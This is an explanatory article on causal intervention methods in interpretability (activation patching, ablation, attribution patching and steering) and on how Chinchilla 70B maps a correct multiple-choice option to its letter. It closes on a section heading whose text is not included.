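# Causal intervention studies on language models of 70 billion parameters and more

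## How researchers intervene inside a language model, and what changes at 70 billion parameters

In a causal intervention study of a language model, a researcher runs the model on a text, overwrites some of the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, lets the run finish, and compares the answer with the one the model gives without the change. If overwriting one small part changes the answer from "Rome" to "Paris", the answer depended on that part. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what neural networks do by working out their internal computations. Intervening gives better evidence than inspection because part of a network can carry information about a question without affecting the output.

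Most of this work has used small models. GPT-2 small, whose internals researchers have probably studied more thoroughly than those of any other language model, has about 120 million parameters (the learned numbers that make up a model). In 2023 a team at Google DeepMind applied the same methods to Chinchilla, which has 70 billion. Studies at that size and above matter mainly because they test whether the methods and findings from small models also apply to larger ones.

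Seventy billion parameters is a conventional threshold, used because developers have released many models at or near that size. Nobody has shown that a model's internals change in any particular way at that point. Commercial laboratories seldom publish the sizes of their models, so outsiders cannot say whether the leading commercial systems are above or below it.

### The parts of the model

The models in these studies are transformers, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next token. At each token position, the model keeps a vector called the residual stream, which starts as a representation of the token. Each layer adds to this vector. An attention head copies information from earlier positions to a later one, and an MLP, the feed-forward block of a layer, works on one position at a time. After the last layer, a matrix turns the residual stream at the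 final position into logits, one raw score for each possible next token, and a further step turns the logits into probabilities. An activation is the output of any of these parts on a given text.

Because the layers only ever add, the logits are a sum of contributions. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, wrote this out for Chinchilla, which has 80 layers with 64 heads each:

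$$\text{logits} = \frac{1}{\text{RMS}}\, W_U \sum_{\ell=1}^{80}\Big(m_\ell + \sum_{i=1}^{64} h_\ell^i\Big)$$

Here $m_\ell$ is the output of the MLP in layer $\ell$, $h_\ell^i$ is the output of head $i$ in that layer, $W_U$ is the final matrix, and RMS is a scaling factor that keeps the residual stream at a standard size. Once the scaling factor is fixed, each component's direct contribution to the output is a separate linear term.

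### Patching one activation

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. For example, the two runs could use these prompts, adapted from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024): "The Colosseum is in the city of" and "The Louvre is in the city of". Because the prompts differ only in the landmark, the model does the same general work of processing English and statements about places in both runs, and swapping activations between them leaves that work unchanged.

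Call the Colosseum prompt clean and the Louvre prompt corrupted. The researcher runs the model on the clean prompt and saves the output of one attention head. Next comes a run on the corrupted prompt, with no interference. In the third run the model gets the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher overwrites that one head's output with the saved value and lets all later layers recompute. With invented numbers, the result might look like this:

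| Run | Logit for "Rome" | Logit for "Paris" | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colosseum prompt | 14.0 | 9.0 | +5.0 |
| Louvre prompt | 9.5 | 12.5 | −3.0 |
| Louvre prompt, one head's output from the Colosseum run | 11.0 | 12.0 | −1.0 |

The patch moved the logit difference by 2.0 out of the 8.0 that separate the two unpatched runs, so patching this head restores 25% of the clean behaviour. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) recommends this measure, scaled so that the corrupted run is 0 and the clean run is 1. The researcher then repeats the third run for each of the other heads.

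In the example, the patched model still answers "Paris", so a study that counted only right and wrong answers would have recorded no effect. Probabilities are better but uneven. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability. The logit difference can also mislead. A patch that merely damaged the model, leaving "Rome" and "Paris" with equal logits, would bring the difference to zero and score 3.0 out of 8.0, or 37.5%, which is higher than the score of the head in the table. It therefore helps to look at the two logits separately, and in the example the logit for "Rome" did rise, by 1.5.

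A patching result always depends on how the two prompts differ. When the other prompt is about the Louvre, the experiment finds the parts of the model that handle the landmark. An Italian sentence about the Colosseum would instead reveal the parts that register the language, and might not reveal those that recall the city.

### Removing a component

Researchers use ablation to test what a model does without a component. The crudest version sets the component's output to zero. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, tried this on GPT-2 small and got noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average output of earlier ones as a kind of constant, and zero may be far from that average. They switched to mean ablation, which replaces the component's output with its average over a set of reference texts. The correct answer in their task depended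 on which of two names a sentence repeated, and their reference texts used the same sentence templates with three unrelated names. The average therefore preserved the information that a name appeared at a given position, but not which name it was.

Resampling ablation replaces a component's value with its value on one other prompt. In Chinchilla, Lieberum and colleagues took the replacement from another multiple-choice question with a different correct answer. The method is activation patching with the corrupted value inserted into the clean run. Because the model does produce such values, the experiment is less likely to measure how the network reacts to values that never occur in normal use.

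The direction of a patch determines what it tests. Copying a clean activation into a corrupted run tests whether that activation is enough to restore the behaviour, while copying a corrupted activation into a clean run tests whether the behaviour needs the clean one. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with an imaginary circuit (a set of components that together produce a behaviour) that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron raises the score of "Prize" when both words are present there. Corrupting either component's output in a clean run removes the answer. In a corrupted run, restoring the neuron's output alone brings the answer back, but restoring the head's output alone does not, because "Peace" is still missing.

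If two attention heads do the same job (redundancy), the behaviour survives when only one is ablated, even though restoring either one is enough to bring it back. Later components can also compensate for the loss of an earlier one (self-repair), so a small ablation effect is weak evidence that a component does not contribute to the behaviour.

### Direct effect, total effect and steering

Patching the head in the table changed the logit difference by 2.0. This is the head's total effect, which includes the changes the patch caused in later components. If the head's own term in the sum of contributions accounts for 0.5, that part is its direct effect, and the other 1.5 reached the output through later heads and MLPs. The early head in the "Nobel Peace" circuit would have a large total effect and no direct effect.

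Direct effects also take less compute to measure than total effects. Since the logits are a sum, a single run of the model yields the direct effects of all components at once, while total effects require a new run for each component. However, measuring direct effects this way requires holding the scaling factor fixed. Lieberum and colleagues consider this safe for ordinary patches but doubtful when researchers zero out components in the last few layers, because those layers contribute most of the residual stream's size.

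Researchers can also intervene with a steering vector, a direction $v$ in the residual stream that they add while the model runs, replacing the activation $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. They often compute $v$ by averaging the activations on texts that involve some concept and subtracting the average on texts that do not. They also have to choose the layer. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) uses patching to justify its choice of layers. The heads that drive a given feature are concentrated near one layer, so the vector is added there.

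A steering vector that works shows that the output responds to that direction, but not that the model uses the direction without the intervention. With a large enough $\alpha$, nearly any vector will change the output somehow. Steering is therefore good evidence that a direction can control the output, but weaker evidence about how the model normally produces an answer.

### Two baselines from 2022

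Two early studies of small models set the standard by which people still judge explanations of larger models.

Wang and colleagues studied unfinished sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names, such as "After Mary and John reached the shop, John handed a drink to". GPT-2 small scored the right name, Mary in this example, above the repeated one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. Roughly, some attention heads detect that "John" has occurred before, and others carry that signal to the end of the sentence, where it turns attention away from "John". A last group, the name movers, copies the name that still receives attention. Working backwards from the output, the team found a circuit of 26 heads in seven groups.

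GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, so the circuit includes 26 of 144 heads, or 18%. The paper's figure of 1.1% counts each head separately at every token position. Comparisons of how concentrated a behaviour is in small and large models depend on which fraction is used.

To test the circuit, the team applied mean ablation to every head outside it, leaving the MLPs alone. The remaining heads kept 87% of the logit difference. The circuit did less well on other tests. When the team removed all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because heads that had not been copying the name began to do so. The hardest test was for completeness, which requires that removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model have the same effect on both. The circuit passed when the heads were chosen at random, but a deliberate search for bad cases found sets where the circuit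 and the model differed by 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The best-known circuit in a small language model therefore reproduced the behaviour well but had serious gaps, and a partial explanation at 70 billion parameters should be compared with that result rather than with a perfect explanation.

It also took a lot of manual work. When Zhang and Nanda reran the task by patching one head at a time and applying a fixed threshold to the logit difference, they detected only one of the three name movers. The original team had used path patching, a finer technique that changes only what one component passes to a chosen later component.

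The other baseline, which concerns facts, comes from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022). The study used GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, and 1,000 statements such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the right continuation is "Seattle". The researchers added random noise to the representation of the subject, here "The Space Needle", and then restored clean activations one at a time, a procedure they called causal tracing.

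The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single residual-stream vector, at the last token of the subject in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. At the same token, restoring MLPs recovered at most 6.6 points and restoring attention at most 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes the end of its name. To support this, they rewrote the weights of one such MLP to insert a new fact. On a standard editing test, the altered model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

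The sharpness of that peak depends on the corruption method. Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment with 145 pairs of real prompts, swapping one subject for another where the original had used noise, and patched groups of adjacent MLP layers. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16 that barely stood out with swapped subjects. Across group sizes, the noise peak was two to five times higher. They suspect that noise pushes the network into states that ordinary text never produces, though they do not call the original result an illusion. This complicates comparisons across model sizes, because a behaviour can look more or less localized when only the corruption method has changed.

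### Counting the runs

Patching needs one run per activation, and larger models have more activations. The table is for a 100-token prompt, with each attention head and each MLP patched separately at each position.

| Model | Parameters | Heads | MLPs | Runs per prompt pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small | about 120 million | 144 | 12 | 15,600 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 1,200 | 48 | 124,800 |
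| 80 layers of 64 heads | 70 billion | 5,120 | 80 | 520,000 |

The last row matches Chinchilla, and Llama-3.1-70B, the open model in several later studies, also has 5,120 heads. From GPT-2 small to 70 billion parameters, the number of runs grows about 33-fold. Each run also takes nearly 600 times as much arithmetic, so the whole sweep takes roughly 20,000 times as much, and the larger model also needs more memory. One prompt pair is never enough, and averaging over 128 pairs would take 66 million runs.

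Models of this size have too many neurons for researchers to intervene on each one separately. In *AtP\**, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) counted 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and token position in Chinchilla for a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

Coarser patches require fewer runs. Patching each head at all positions together takes 5,120 runs, and patching the whole residual stream at each layer and position takes 8,000. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with coarse patches anyway, then moving to finer ones. To test every fine-grained component, though, researchers usually use an approximation.

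### Attribution patching and its errors

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed replacing the half a million runs with a little calculus. Run the model once on each prompt and save all activations. Then make one backward pass on the corrupted run, the same computation that training uses, to get the gradient of the logit difference with respect to every activation: how fast the difference changes as each number changes slightly. The estimated effect of patching an activation $a$ is

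$$\hat{\Delta} = (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot \frac{\partial\, \text{LD}}{\partial a}\bigg|_{a_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

where LD is the logit difference. Suppose the head from the earlier example had an output of just two numbers, (1.0, 0.5) on the corrupted prompt and (3.0, 0.0) on the clean one, with gradient (0.8, −0.4). The change is (2.0, −0.5), and the estimate is 1.6 + 0.2 = 1.8, against the 2.0 that the actual patch gave. A backward pass costs about as much as two forward ones, so the price for all components together is equivalent to about four runs.

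The estimate treats the rest of the network as linear, although it is not. Nanda found that the approximation works well for the outputs of individual heads but poorly for large changes, such as replacing the entire residual stream. Kramár and colleagues identified two ways it can miss important components. First, a head may already place nearly all its attention on one token, so the gradient is close to zero even though a full swap would move the attention elsewhere. Second, a component's direct and indirect effects may nearly cancel, so a small error in one of them can shrink the estimate to almost zero.

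To fix the first problem, they recompute the attention weights exactly and approximate only what comes after. For the second, they repeat the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient at that layer each time, and average the sizes of the resulting estimates. At 80 layers that means 80 more backward passes, which is still very little computation compared with 520,000 runs. They then check the highest-ranked components with real patches. This check exposes false alarms, but a component whose estimate is near zero is never checked, so misses are the more serious error.

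Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared attribution patching estimates with exact patches for the five heads with the largest true effects. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average error was about 20% of the range of true effects on the repeated-names task and 53% on factual recall. Most of the error came from curvature in the layers after the patched component. The leading error term is $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^{\top} H \delta$, where $\delta$ is the change in the activation and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Additional backward passes can compute this term. Correcting for it in five small steps cut the error to 3.5% on the names task, but only to 49% on factual recall.

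These tests stopped at 9 billion parameters. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, tested another approach on models of up to 32 billion. On a single prompt, the estimates for many components are wrong in the same direction, so the team measured a small sample of neurons exactly and shifted all the unmeasured estimates by the sample's median error. In Qwen3-32B, this lowered the average error by a useful but modest 14% to 18% compared with using the same computing time to check the largest estimates.

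At least one study has compared the two methods directly at 70 billion parameters. Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, gave Llama-3.1-70B abstract patterns to complete (AAABAAA, with B as the answer) and scored its heads by both methods. The scores correlated at 0.983, and the two methods shared 95% of their top 20 heads. This is reassuring for finding a short list of important heads, but the comparison covers only one task, and the approximation was expected to do well on head outputs. A few heads with large effects can also produce a correlation that high even if the methods gave different scores to the thousands of heads with small effects.

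## Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla 70B: finding the components that pick the letter

Lieberum and colleagues wanted a task that Chinchilla 70B could do and smaller versions of the model could not. They chose MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a benchmark of roughly 16,000 questions on 57 subjects, from high school biology to professional accounting. Each question has four options labelled A to D, and the model must answer with a letter.

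Answering correctly requires a model to work out which option is right and then produce its letter. To separate these two abilities, the team scored three Chinchilla models on both the letter and the option text they ranked highest.

| Chinchilla model | Correct by letter | Correct by option text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1B | 25% | 27% |
| 7B | 26% | 32% |
| 70B | 68% | 65% |

The 7B model's 32% is modestly above the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that the model had some knowledge it could not turn into letters. A synthetic test required no knowledge, because the answer was already in the prompt. Each question gave a fragment of a word, such as "concent", and asked which of four options matched it. Only the 70B model beat chance. The smaller models' average negative log probability for the right letter was ln 4 ≈ 1.39, the same as for an even guess among four. They had apparently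 learned to reply with one of the four letters, but not how to choose among them.

The team therefore left aside how Chinchilla recalls facts and studied only how it gets from the right option to the right letter.

### Whether the task needs a large model

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), which popularized the idea of abilities that appear only at scale, had used the same jump on MMLU as an example. It reported that the 7B versions of Chinchilla and of Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, scored around 25% in all four of the benchmark's subject groups. In a footnote, Lieberum and colleagues suspected that the jump occurred because multiple-choice questions were rare in the training data, rather than because of any inherent difficulty.

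Later evidence mostly supports the footnote. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, compared 56 models of 70 million to 70 billion parameters. Models from after November 2023 scored about 7 percentage points higher on MMLU than older models trained with the same amount of compute. They then gave every model the same extra training on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and the gap shrank to half a point. Older models improved the most, and some that had scored at chance made double-digit gains.

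Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested the effect of format more directly in a second experiment, using two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag. These usually score a model on the text of each option, and with that scoring the newer models had an advantage of about one point or less. When the researchers rewrote the same questions with lettered options, the advantage grew to 11 or 12 points. The questions tested the same knowledge as before, so the difference came from the format.

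Small models can now do the task. In *IronLLM*, Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) tested five models of 0.6 to 1 billion parameters on MMLU with lettered options, and the models scored between 45% and 56%. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) gives 71.1% for Qwen3-4B and 74.2% for Qwen3.5-4B, both above Chinchilla's 68% with about a seventeenth of the parameters. However, *Project Greenhouse* (2026) reports a score of only 25.9% for a model of 1.6 billion parameters trained on just 400 billion tokens.

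A single model can also acquire the skill abruptly during training. In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) tested versions of Olmo 7B from successive points in training on questions that state the answer outright (corn is yellow; what color is corn?). Accuracy rose from near chance to near 100% between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps.

So the task no longer requires a model of Chinchilla's size, and probably never did. The study still works as a test of methods, because 5,120 attention heads are just as hard to search whatever the task. But the mechanism in Chinchilla may not be specific to large models, and researchers can look for it in models that take far less compute to study.

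### Scoring each component

For the circuit analysis, the team used six MMLU topics on which Chinchilla did particularly well, assuming the circuit would be easier to find there. Unlike the prompts used for the scores above, these contained no worked examples. Each ended with "Answer: (" so that the next token had to be a bare letter. Without the open bracket, Chinchilla would have spread its probability over several nearly identical tokens, such as the letter with and without a space in front.

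The first step was to compute each component's direct effect, its own term in the sum that makes up the logits. If $f(p)$ is the component's output at the final token of prompt $p$, its contribution to all the logits is

$$\Delta(p) = \frac{1}{\text{RMS}_p}\, W_U f(p)$$

where $W_U$ is the final (or unembedding) matrix and $\text{RMS}_p$ is the scaling factor, the root mean square of the final residual stream. This calculation is known as direct logit attribution.

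The raw contribution can mislead, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. A component that raises A, B, C and D equally does not help to choose among them. The team therefore kept only the four letters and subtracted their average:

$$\Delta_{\text{net}}(p) = \Delta_{ABCD}(p) - \text{mean}\big[\Delta_{ABCD}(p)\big]$$

The component's score on the prompt is the entry for the correct letter. As an invented example, suppose a component's output is just the two numbers (4, 2) and the scaling factor is 2.

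| Letter | Row of $W_U$ | Row times output | Divided by RMS | Minus the mean of 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (1.5, 1) | 8 | 4 | +2 |
| B | (0.5, 0) | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| C | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| D | (0.5, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The same component output scores +2 if the right answer is A and −1 if it is C, even though the output raised the logit for C.

The team could instead have subtracted the average over the whole vocabulary, but that would also have counted components that raise all four letters above other words. The team found several of these during early exploration. They are part of how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions, but the team chose a measure that excludes them because it wanted to know how the model selects one letter from the four.

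### Forty-five components

The team averaged the scores over 128 prompts. A few components had fairly large direct effects, and many had small ones. The top 45 components (32 attention heads and 13 MLPs) were less than 1% of the model's components but accounted for 80% of the total positive direct effect. That total excludes components whose effect was consistently negative, so the 80% is not a share of the net effect in favour of the right letter.

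Direct logit attribution only reads values from a normal run, so the team also tested the list causally. They drew two unrelated questions with different correct letters, for example B for the first and D for the second. They ran the model on the first question, overwrote the outputs of all 45 components with their values from the second, and checked whether the model now answered D. Across 128 prompts for each target letter, the patch recovered most of the accuracy and loss (the negative log probability of the correct letter) that Chinchilla gets when it reads the second question without patching.

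This test is demanding in that everything before the patched components had processed the wrong question. Still, some success was expected, because the team had selected these components for writing the letter into the output. The main new finding is that later parts of the model do not undo the change. Lieberum and colleagues point out that a patch in this direction finds a cross-section of the circuit. It identifies components that the answer passes through, but not the earlier ones that produced it.

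For this reason, the 45 components cannot be compared with the 26 heads of the repeated-names circuit in GPT-2 small. The share of heads is much smaller in Chinchilla (about 0.6%, compared with 18% in GPT-2 small), but the GPT-2 circuit includes the early stages of its task, while the Chinchilla list covers only the last stage. The number 45 also depends on the 80% cutoff.

Most of the 13 MLPs contributed strongly when one or two particular letters were correct, and had little or even a harmful effect when the others were. In Olmo 7B, by contrast, Wiegreffe and colleagues found that attention heads determined the letter and the MLPs raised all four letters about equally. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because an MLP that raised all four letters equally would score zero on the Chinchilla measure and so would not be among the 13. Still, Chinchilla has MLPs that favour particular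 letters, and nobody has worked out what their neurons do.

### Four kinds of head

The team sorted the 32 heads by where they attend. A head computes a query vector at the current position, and a key vector and a value vector at each earlier position. The better a key matches the query, the more attention that position receives, and the head then copies forward a mix of the values weighted by attention. A head can attend strongly to a token and still copy almost nothing if the value vector there is short, so the team multiplied the attention at each position by the length of its value vector.

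They described four groups:

- Correct-letter heads attend from the final token to the label of the right option, wherever it is in the list. Head 62 in layer 40, which has the largest direct effect of all, belongs to this group.
- Uniform heads attend about equally to all four labels.
- Single-letter heads attend mostly to one fixed label, whichever option is correct.
- Amplification heads are in late layers and attend to the last few tokens. The team guessed from this that they strengthen information that is already in the residual stream.

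The groups are not sharply separated, and a few heads did not fit any of them. The rest of the study focused mostly on the correct-letter heads, because only they seem to carry out a general procedure for choosing a letter.

The single-letter heads are harder to explain. A transformer processes each position using only the text up to that point, and the label A comes before any of the options, so a head that reads only the activations at that label gets no information about whether A is correct. Label D is a partial exception, because the first three options precede it. Several such heads might still select the right letter together. In an online discussion of the work posted by Lieberum and colleagues, one of the researchers had a hunch that some of these heads are incomplete versions of correct-letter heads, but the team never looked into it.

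The final heads attend to the option labels, not the option texts. This rules out a simple mechanism in which the model copies each label onto the text of its option, then finds the right text and reads the label off it. Each label also comes before its own text, so it cannot hold information about whether that text is right. Most likely, the model has already identified the right option by this stage, and the heads attend to its label only to get the letter.

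Lieberum and colleagues could not exclude an alternative, in which a head finds the answer and its letter in one step. A later label can carry information about earlier options, for example that B was right, and a head could use it to do this. They thought that head 45 in layer 30 might do something similar. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, found this kind of information in a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, where the activations at a label differ according to whether the option just before it was correct.

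### From the option text to the letter

If the correct-letter heads already have the answer when they attend to a label, an earlier component must have supplied it. The team used path patching to look for that source. For each component, they changed only what its output at the final token contributed to the queries of the correct-letter heads, then measured how much attention moved to the correct label.

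Three of the six heads that stood out (head 51 in layer 19, head 18 in layer 24 and head 20 in layer 26) attend from the final token to the last token of the correct option's text. The team called these content gatherers. They sometimes split their attention between the texts of two options, perhaps because the model is uncertain. The other three heads attend mostly to the last two tokens of the prompt and resemble amplification heads. They may clean up the signal from the content gatherers, but this is speculation.

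Head 18 in layer 24 has the strongest and most consistent influence. It writes little directly to the output, but patching it has a very large total effect because it changes where the correct-letter heads attend.

For a correct-letter head to work, the label it attends to must also carry information about which letter it is. The team calculated how much each head would raise the right letter's score if it attended only to that letter's label. They applied the calculation to the residual stream at different depths, and the effect grew steadily from layer to layer. Almost all of it came from MLPs, mostly after layer 15, and was spread across many of them. These MLPs behaved the same way whichever option was correct, as expected if they only record that a label is, say, a B. Different correct-letter heads drew on different MLPs, so even this simple information does not seem to have a single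 shared format.

In the proposed flow, information moves from the text of the correct option through the content gatherers to the correct-letter heads, and then to the output. The evidence is stronger for some of these links than for others.

| Link | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| Each option's text is summarized at its last token | Not tested |
| Content gatherers move the right option's content to the final token | Attention patterns |
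| Content gatherers direct the correct-letter heads to the right label | Path patching |
| MLPs supply the letter's identity at the label | Calculation, without an intervention |
| The same MLPs make each label recognizable to the correct-letter heads | Not tested |
| Correct-letter heads raise the right letter in the output | Direct effects, and patching together with the rest of the 45 |
| Amplification heads strengthen the result | A guess from their position and attention patterns |

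The biggest gap is that the team did not find out how the content gatherers come to attend to the right option. They guessed that these heads carry a compressed version of the question and match it against a summary of each option. If so, much of what people would call answering the question happens in a part of the model that the study did not examine. The later steps seem to be specific to the format rather than to the knowledge involved, because the team found largely the same components when they repeated the analysis on the synthetic questions.

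Experiments on smaller models broadly support the idea of two stages. Wong and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activations of Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B to predict which option the model would choose. In the middle layers, right after the last option, a classifier could already predict the winning option's position in the list. When the researchers shuffled the letters but left the options in place, predictions at that point still followed the option and failed for the letter. Close to the answer, the reverse was true. Using patching to overwrite the information the classifiers had picked up changed almost nothing just after the options and had a large effect only at the final token. The experiment therefore shows that the early signal exists, but not that the model relies on it.

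Wong and colleagues also note that analyses confined to the last token may miss earlier steps, and most of the Chinchilla analysis concerns that token. In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) report a related result in open models from four families that switched to a wrong option after reading a persuasive passage. Restoring the normal output of one or a few heads in the middle layers brought back much of the probability of the right answer. These heads copy whichever option they attend to, and persuasion works mainly by shifting their attention. They seem similar to Chinchilla's content gatherers because both pass on a choice among options, but Sun and colleagues distinguish their heads from the correct-letter heads.

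### Results that did not fit

Patching the 45 components one at a time gave the most awkward results. A component with a large direct effect should normally also have a large total effect, but the two agreed only loosely. Head 18 in layer 24 is an exception that is well explained by its influence on the correct-letter heads. There is no such explanation for why the two components with the largest direct effects, including the correct-letter head in layer 40, had much smaller total effects.

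Lieberum and colleagues suggested several possible causes but did not test any of them. Later parts of the model may reduce logits that are too large, as a kind of confidence calibration. Mixing activations from two unrelated questions may have side effects. Keeping the scaling factor fixed may also have distorted the direct effects.

The total effect of a single component also varied widely across 1,024 prompts. Head 26 in layer 30 had a median effect of zero but a considerable effect on some prompts. An average over prompts would make such a head look unimportant.

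The strangest result was that almost all of the 45 components had a negative total effect when the right answer was B. Inserting a component's output from a question whose answer was B made the model less likely to answer B. The team suspected self-repair but had no other explanation. Self-repair would at least be consistent with the joint patch, because changing all 45 components at once leaves fewer to compensate.

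The list of 45 components may include some false positives. Some components may have a large direct effect that later ones cancel, in which case they contribute nothing to the answer. Lieberum and colleagues recommend, in principle, keeping only components that also have a large total effect. They didn't do this here because the total effects varied so much and changed sign with the letter.

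## What the correct-letter heads compute, and where the explanation fails

A correct-letter head attends to the label of the right option, but its attention pattern does not show what information the head uses to identify that label. Lieberum and colleagues tried to describe this information precisely enough to predict the heads' behaviour on new kinds of prompt. Their simple description works well when the options are labelled A to D, but only partly when they are labelled with other letters.

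### Splitting the queries and keys

An attention head scores each key by its dot product with the query. It then exponentiates the scores and rescales them to sum to one, which gives the attention weights. For a correct-letter head, the relevant query is at the final token and the relevant keys are at the four labels.

The team collected these vectors on 1,024 MMLU prompts and split each query and key into its average over the whole set ($\mu$) and the remainder that is specific to the prompt ($\delta$). The score then has three terms:

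$$q \cdot k = k_\mu \cdot (q_\mu + q_\delta) + k_\delta \cdot q_\mu + k_\delta \cdot q_\delta$$

The first term uses the average key, which is the same for all four labels, so it cannot favour one label over another. It can still raise the labels above other words, and the team guessed that the average query does this.

Only the third term, the product of the prompt-specific parts of the query and key, was informative about which label was correct. The second term, which combines the average query with the prompt-specific part of the key, could have picked out the correct label if that part of the key carried a signal of correctness, but the team found no such signal. Each label comes before its own option, so the query has to supply the information about which label is correct.

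### Three dimensions are enough

Each query and key in Chinchilla has 128 components. To find out how many dimensions the heads need, the team used singular value decomposition, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The first three directions captured roughly 65% to 80% of the variance in the prompt-specific queries and keys, depending on the head. For the values, which the team did not centre, three directions captured 80% to 90%.

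Three dimensions are unsurprising, because four points whose average is zero always fit into three dimensions, so a head needs no more to tell four labels apart. The more informative result is that the other dimensions could be removed without harm. The team took the query and the label keys from a question with a different right answer, kept only their components along the three directions, and computed the resulting attention. They then inserted this attention pattern at the final token of the original run, leaving the values unchanged. The loss was the same as with the full vectors. Both versions recovered less than the earlier patch of all 45 components, because they changed only the correct-letter heads.

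In head 62 of layer 40, the keys form four tight clusters at the corners of a tetrahedron. The queries point in the same directions as the matching keys but are more scattered, perhaps because the model is sometimes unsure of the answer. An invented example shows why this arrangement works. Let the prompt-specific keys be

| Label | Key | Dot product with the query (−1, 1, −1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
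| A | (1, 1, 1) | −1 |
| B | (1, −1, −1) | −1 |
| C | (−1, 1, −1) | 3 |
| D | (−1, −1, 1) | −1 |

When the answer is C, the query matches the key at C and is equally far from the other three keys. After exponentiation, C gets about 95% of the attention among the four labels.

In every correct-letter head, the cluster centres for at least two letters overlapped significantly, so the model probably needs several heads to separate all four.

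### Testing "Nth item in a list"

In ordinary prompts the second label is always B, so analyzing those prompts alone cannot show whether a direction encodes "second item" or "the letter B". Lieberum and colleagues guessed that the directions encode an item's place in the list. To test this, they changed the prompts but kept the three directions computed from the original ones. If the directions encode only place, the compressed attention should work equally well with any labels.

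| Change to the prompt | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Periods or semicolons between the options instead of line breaks | No significant difference |
| No introductory sentence | No significant difference |
| Capital letters in alphabetical order, such as MNOP | Usually a weaker signal along the three directions |
| Random capital letters, such as OEBP | A third to a half of the loss recovered |
| The numbers 1 to 4 | Almost no contribution from the heads, and poor answers from the model itself |

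The first two results show that the heads do not depend on the exact layout of the question. The most important result, for random letters, is mixed. Some of what the heads use must be general, or the directions derived from the letters A to D would have recovered nothing. The incomplete recovery has at least two possible explanations. Part of the signal may encode the specific letters, or the model may have a general signal for list position that is weaker for labels that were rare in training.

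Comparing MNOP with OEBP might have helped to decide between these. MNOP keeps the alphabetical order but drops the familiar letters, so the comparison would show how much order alone contributes. The paper's discussion does not make this comparison.

The number test is hard to interpret. Chinchilla's tokenizer treats "(1)" as a single token, so the team had to write the labels as "1:" and reword the end of the prompt. They also had to count several forms of the answer, including the word "one". Even with these changes, Chinchilla did badly without any intervention, so the test provides little evidence about how the model would do the task. In an informal check, the values at the number labels seemed intact but the attention to them was near zero, so the failure was in matching queries to keys rather than in copying the label.

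When the labels were changed, the keys in head 62 of layer 40 still pointed in nearly their original directions, and the queries mostly did too (cosine similarities above 0.6). But both were shorter, more so with numbers than with random letters. Shorter vectors can make the signal too weak to determine the answer, even if it keeps its meaning. In the invented example, halving every vector cuts the gap in scores between C and the other labels from 4 to 1, and the attention on C falls from 95% to 48%.

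### Place in the list or position in the text

The patching experiment makes it unlikely that the heads instead rely on absolute position, for example with a query that matches whatever token is 110th in the prompt. The two questions in each pair were independent samples of different lengths, so their labels were at different token positions, and a query for position 110 would have pointed to the wrong place after the patch. Attention would then have failed with both the full and the compressed vectors, and the clusters would have been more spread out. Lieberum and colleagues consider this only a partial refutation, and position may still make a smaller contribution.

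### Writing the head as a program

The team then tried to summarize a correct-letter head as a short program. In paraphrase:

```
label_places = keys at the labels
answer_place = query at the final token
chosen_label = the label whose place best matches answer_place
raise the logit of the letter at chosen_label
```

The program is ordinary attention with descriptive names for the vectors, and those names are its main weakness. "Place" implies that the labels ABCD, VXYZ and 1234 should all give the same result, but they don't. The program also omits the vectors' lengths, which the changed-label tests suggest determine whether the mechanism works. It can't reliably predict the result for a list with mixed labels such as 1, 2, C, D.

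The last line is also limited, because the three value directions that work for A to D fail for other labels, as one would expect if the values encode the letter itself. The heads may not even be able to raise the logits of arbitrary other labels. Lieberum and colleagues concluded that code of this kind may be enough for a coarse account of a whole circuit, but that detailed predictions probably require the linear algebra. That seems right, though it falls well short of the goal of turning a network into readable code.

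### Place and letter in smaller models

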